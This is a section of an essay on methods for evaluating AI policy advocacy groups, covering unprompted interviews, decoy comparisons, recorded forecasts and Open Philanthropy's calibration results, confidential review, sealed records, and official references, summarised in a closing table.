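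### Interviews that don't name the group

When an evaluator asks an official about a group by name, the official may be polite, or may give the group credit he wouldn't have thought to give unprompted. One remedy is to hide which group, or even which subject, the interview is about.

The Harvard Family Research Project developed "bellwether" interviews while evaluating a programme to expand preschool in California. Bellwethers are influential people, such as legislators, journalists and business leaders, whose work requires them to follow many issues. The interviewer tells them the conversation will be about policy, without mentioning preschool, and begins by asking which issues they expect the government to act on. If they bring up preschool before the interviewer does, it has probably reached the political agenda, though the interviews can't show who put it there. An AI policy group could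 use such interviews to see whether officials raise the loss of control over AI unprompted, but it would have to repeat them over several years to see a change, and press coverage of AI might explain the change just as well as the group's work.

Evaluators can compare organisations by asking officials about many at once. *Listening to Leaders* (2015), by the research group AidData, used a survey of nearly 6,750 policymakers and others working on development in 126 poorer countries. They rated the foreign governments and international bodies that had advised them, so no single organisation was the obvious subject. Donors that relied heavily on technical assistance, sending experts instead of money, tended to get lower ratings. This is a useful warning for think tanks, and it is consistent with the weak effects of expert briefings in American legislatures. However, officials may also rate donors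 higher simply because they bring money.

A rating still only measures what officials say. They may not know that a group's memo reached them through a junior colleague, and they may not like to admit that a lobbyist changed their mind. An evaluator can get some idea of how large these errors are by also asking officials about a decoy, a respectable group that did no work on the decision. If 40% of officials credit the real group and 30% credit the decoy, most of the real group's credit probably comes from its general reputation.

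These methods don't work well with three officials in a French ministry, who will guess at once which group sent the interviewer. It is better for the interviewer to name no group, ask each official to recount a decision from the beginning, and compare their accounts with each other and with the drafts.

An evaluator can also look at what officials do. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen describe a scorecard that the Aspen Institute's evaluators designed for a client that wanted more champions in Congress. A member gets one point for attending an event on the client's issue, two for signing a letter to policymakers and five for pressing influential agency officials to act. This is a better guide than a count of meetings like the Center for AI Policy's, because the points depend on what the member does, not what the group does. But the client chose the weights, and a member's score can also rise because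 of a news story or a worried constituent.

### Forecasts written down in advance

All these methods are applied after the events, when people who know the outcome tend to think they expected it. A dated forecast can't be changed afterwards to fit the outcome.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has asked its staff for such forecasts for years. When staff investigate a grant, they write down how likely various outcomes are if they make the grant, and later record whether those outcomes happened. Javier Prieto analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and had a clear answer. Prieto found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events to which staff gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. But events that staff thought almost certain happened less often than they expected.

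The average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 one gets by answering 50% every time. Forecasters can also be well calibrated without being able to tell a good grant from a bad one. If 70% of the events in a set happen, someone who gives each of them a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Judging the staff's skill requires checking whether the grants they were more hopeful about did better.

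The study is still more than most funders have published about themselves. But it covers only about a quarter of the predictions, the ones that came due soonest. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, so they could have interpreted unclear results generously. Coefficient Giving's more recent account of its hits-based approach gives no newer accuracy figures.

Forecasts like these tend to be about outputs, such as whether a grantee will hire a director or publish a report by a certain date. Outputs suit forecasting because staff can check them while the grant is still running, nobody is likely to dispute the result, and staff can learn from it in time for the next decision. Impact may take twenty years to appear, and judging it may then depend on what would have happened without the grant.

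Suppose a grant officer thinks that a bill has a 12% chance of passing with the grant and a 10% chance without it. The grant's value lies entirely in that two-point difference. But the officer can test only one of the two forecasts, because the grant is either made or not, and the bill's passage would fit both forecasts almost equally well. The officer would need well over a thousand similar grants to find out whether the true rate with funding was 12% or 10%.

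Funders can at least forecast outcomes closer to impact than whether a think tank will publish its report. A grant officer could estimate the chance that a ministry will adopt one of the report's recommendations within three years, and ask a few outsiders who know the ministry to estimate the chance that it would do so without the report. If the funder publishes all of these forecasts once they come due, including those that were badly wrong, other donors can see whether it usually expects too much.

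### Getting at private work

Better methods don't help much if evaluators can't see private memos. Groups and funders could let others check their private work without publishing it immediately, but each way of doing this is open to abuse.

A funder could hire a confidential outside reviewer, who reads the memos, talks to officials and publishes only a verdict. The obvious danger is that the group chooses what the reviewer sees. It's much safer if the group hands over a complete list and the reviewer picks from it at random. Say a group claims 20 private successes and eight of them are false. If the reviewer checks five at random, the chance that all five are genuine is only about 5%:

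(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) × (9/17) × (8/16) ≈ 0.05

Five successes chosen by the group would of course all be genuine.

The reviewer may also have a conflict of interest. One who hopes for more work from the same funder has a reason to reach the conclusions the funder wants, and one who works in AI policy may be reviewing a competitor or a friend. An experienced evaluator from another field, such as public health, would have fewer ties but would need longer to understand the politics. Funders can also choose not to publish a bad review. Open Philanthropy had understandable reasons for not publishing its case studies, but a funder with something to hide could give the same reasons. It would help if the funder promised, before the review started, to publish a short verdict, favorable or not.

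Groups could also seal their records and open them after a fixed number of years, as governments already do. The US Senate generally opens its committees' records after 20 years and the House after 30. An AI policy group would need a much shorter period, perhaps three to five years, for anyone to learn from the records in time. Many of the officials would have moved on by then, though some might be less frank with the group if they knew when its memos would become public.

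A group that keeps its own sealed records can easily abuse them. If a law might contain any of three provisions, the group could write eight memos, each recommending a different combination, and later open only the one that matches the law. To prevent this, the group could deposit every memo with a library or law firm when it sends the memo to officials, and let the library or firm open them all on the agreed date. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint proves that the memo existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that an official read it.

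References from officials are cheaper and quicker than either of these methods, but the most easily biased by favours. A group will suggest officials who like it. An official may praise a group that has been useful to him, or unfairly criticise one that criticised his ministry in public, which would punish the independence that donors should want. The reviewer should therefore choose whom to ask, include some officials who turned the group down, and not show the group their answers. Former officials have less to gain by being kind, although their memories will be worse.

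A donor with $50,000 to give can't pay for all of these methods and doesn't need to. The right one depends on what makes the group hard to judge. None of the methods in the table shows whether a policy did more good than harm.

| Method | Obstacle it reduces | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judgement of organisations and portfolios | Luck in single campaigns | Outsiders can't check it, and the evaluator may share the group's friends |
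| Process tracing | Doubt about who caused a particular decision | The best evidence is often private, and the change might have happened anyway |
| Contribution analysis | Credit shared among many groups | The size of a group's share may stay vague |
| Outcome harvesting | Results that no target anticipated | Failures drop out unless there is a list of attempts |
| Interviews that don't name the group | Polite or prompted praise | Officials may not know what influenced them, and a few officials will guess the group |
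| Forecasts recorded in advance | Hindsight, and excuses for failed bets | They mostly cover outputs, because impact comes late and needs a counterfactual |
| Confidential outside review | Private work | Donors have to trust the reviewer and whoever pays for the review |
| Sealed records opened later | Claims rewritten after the event | The evidence may come too late to guide decisions about AI |
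| References chosen by the reviewer | Private relationships | Officials may return favours or settle scores |
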